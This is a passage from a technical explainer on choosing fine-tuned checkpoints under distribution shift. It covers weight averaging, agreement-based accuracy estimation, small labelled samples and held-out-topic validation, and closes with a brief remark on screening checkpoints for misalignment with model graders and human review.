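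Results for language models are weaker than those for CLIP, which improved on both in-distribution and shifted accuracy. *CapTrack* (2026) mixed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a version fine-tuned on legal text and found a steady trade-off, in which a larger share of the fine-tuned weights improved legal performance but damaged other abilities. *MergeBench* (2025), a benchmark for combining specialised language models, likewise found that mixtures closer to the base model forget less. The trade-off is still useful because a developer can adjust α after training.

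Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of its base version sometimes fails. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tried this with three 7-billion-parameter models. Adding even a small share of the base weights made two of them worse, one severely. The third improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. The paper suggests this happened because the models had moved unusually far from their starting weights. In *CFA* (2026), which tested a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, averaging scored more than 15 points below the paper's own method on the target task, navigation.

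The most positive language result comes from mixing the weights of an early and a late fine-tuned checkpoint. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that the last checkpoint was best at solving a problem on the first try, while an early one was more likely to find a right answer within many tries. The mixture beat the last checkpoint on the first try and the early checkpoint over many tries. With Gemma-2-2B on competition mathematics, it did 5% to 7% better than the last checkpoint when allowed many tries. The improvement is in how varied the answers are, so mixing may not help with a shift in topic or language.

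Results outside language are also mixed. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), an equal mixture raised one score on held-out bird photographs from 71.6% to 82.3% without lowering the matching score on the training task, though the experiment used only one seed. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a mixture of two speech recognition models had an error rate of 8.71% on shifted recordings, between the two models' own rates of 7.95% and 9.18%.

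Whether averaging helps may depend largely on how well the initial model handles the shifted data. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found that averaging helped on DomainNet, where CLIP is already strong, but not on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs where it is weak. However, Wortsman and colleagues gained 6.2 points on iWildCam, so averaging can sometimes help there too. Averaging makes sense for abilities that fine-tuning damages, since the initial model still has them. When fine-tuning improves shifted accuracy, as on the new topics that Waldis and colleagues tested, averaging with the initial model could undo some of the improvement.

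### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Some methods estimate shifted accuracy without labels for the shifted test data. The best known uses the agreement among several models, where the agreement between two models is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer. Measuring agreement requires the inputs but not their labels.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, for many neural networks, when ID and shifted accuracy follow a straight line across a set of models, ID and shifted agreement between pairs of those models follow nearly the same line. A developer can therefore fit the line to the agreements and use it to predict shifted accuracy.

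Suppose pairs of models that agree on 80% of ID inputs agree on 60% of shifted ones, and pairs that agree on 90% of ID inputs agree on 75% of shifted ones. The line through these two points is

shifted = 1.5 × ID − 60

For a model with 86% ID accuracy, the predicted shifted accuracy is 1.5 × 86 − 60 = 69%. In practice, the developer first rescales the percentages, as for effective robustness. The developer can also check whether the agreements fall on a line, and distrust the prediction if they don't. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal.

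If the line slopes upwards, the simple version of this method ranks checkpoints exactly as ID accuracy does, because a higher ID accuracy always gives a higher prediction. In the invented run, it would keep checkpoint 4 whichever curve was true. A developer can use it to predict that the model will do badly on the shifted data, but not to detect that shifted accuracy peaked early.

The method also needs models that make different mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* found that when models are fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, only starting them from different random heads reliably makes their mistakes differ. Checkpoints from one run all start from the same head, and many generative models are fine-tuned without a new head.

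Chang and colleagues tested a label-free rule that keeps the checkpoint whose predictions are closest to the majority's. They tested it only on ID data, but it could also work on unlabelled shifted inputs. Unlike the line, it could select a checkpoint with lower ID accuracy. However, the majority can be wrong. If four of five checkpoints still use the word-overlap shortcut and the fifth has unlearned it, the rule will reject the fifth because it disagrees with the others.

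### With labels, without them and with neither

A developer with a small labelled sample of the shifted data can test checkpoints on it, but the sample has to be large enough to detect the differences that matter. On curve A, checkpoint 2 is 7 points better than checkpoint 5. If exactly one of the two is right on 15% of the inputs, the measured difference has a standard error of about 5 points with 50 labelled examples and about 3 points with 200. Even with 200 examples, the developer would often be unable to tell checkpoints 2 and 3 apart, because they differ by only 2 points.

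Testing a few widely spaced checkpoints, rather than all of them, makes it less likely that the best score is due to luck. One or two mixtures of the initial and final weights are also worth testing. The selected model's score will still be too optimistic, so the developer should measure its accuracy on labelled examples that were not used to choose it, as Chang and colleagues did with their two halves. If no checkpoint is clearly better than the last, the last is a reasonable default.

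The labelled examples may be more useful for teaching the model than for choosing a checkpoint. Ferraz and colleagues trained a version of their Ministral agent with recorded solutions to similar tasks in its prompt. This agent completed 31% of the hard ALFWorld tasks without any recordings and 84% with a library of 15 recorded attempts at hard tasks, with no further training. That 53-point gain is far larger than the gain from choosing a better checkpoint usually is, although household tasks of the same type are unusually similar to each other.

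A developer with only unlabelled shifted data can start by measuring how often two checkpoints disagree. If they give the same answer to 98% of the inputs, their accuracies on those inputs can't differ by more than 2 points, and the choice between them hardly matters. If they disagree often and the developer can get a few labels, the best inputs to label are the ones they disagree on. For example, if two checkpoints disagree on 120 of 1,000 inputs, they are both right or both wrong on the other 880, so labelling the 120 is enough to find the exact difference in accuracy over all 1,000. If one checkpoint is right on 80 of the 120 and the other on 30, the first is 5 points more accurate overall.

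Unlabelled inputs also make it easy to count failures unrelated to knowledge, such as answers in an invalid format, in the wrong language or cut off at the length limit. An early checkpoint with many of these failures may need more training, while a sudden increase late in a run is a reason to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

A developer with no shifted data can often build a substitute from the training data. If the examples come from several topics or sources, the developer can withhold one, fine-tune on the rest and see when accuracy on the withheld part peaks. Repeating this with a different topic or source each time shows whether the peak comes at a similar point. Accuracy on the real shift could still peak at a different point, since the best checkpoint often differs between shifted test sets. But this method at least measures accuracy under a shift, which validation on in-distribution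 data does not.

If even that isn't possible, the evidence favours training for a fixed length and using the last checkpoint over stopping at the lowest validation loss. Results on similar tasks are the best guide to the length. If the initial model can already do the task, averaging the initial and final weights equally may be a useful hedge, but the developer should check the averaged model's ID accuracy first, given the failures with 7-billion-parameter models.

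Misalignment is easier to test for than most shifts because the developer can write unrelated questions before training starts and have another language model grade the answers. Grades from a single model are imprecise, and the two graders that Schreiber and Goldstein compared agreed only moderately. A large drop in grades between checkpoints should still be visible. Someone should read the answers around that point before deciding which checkpoint to release.
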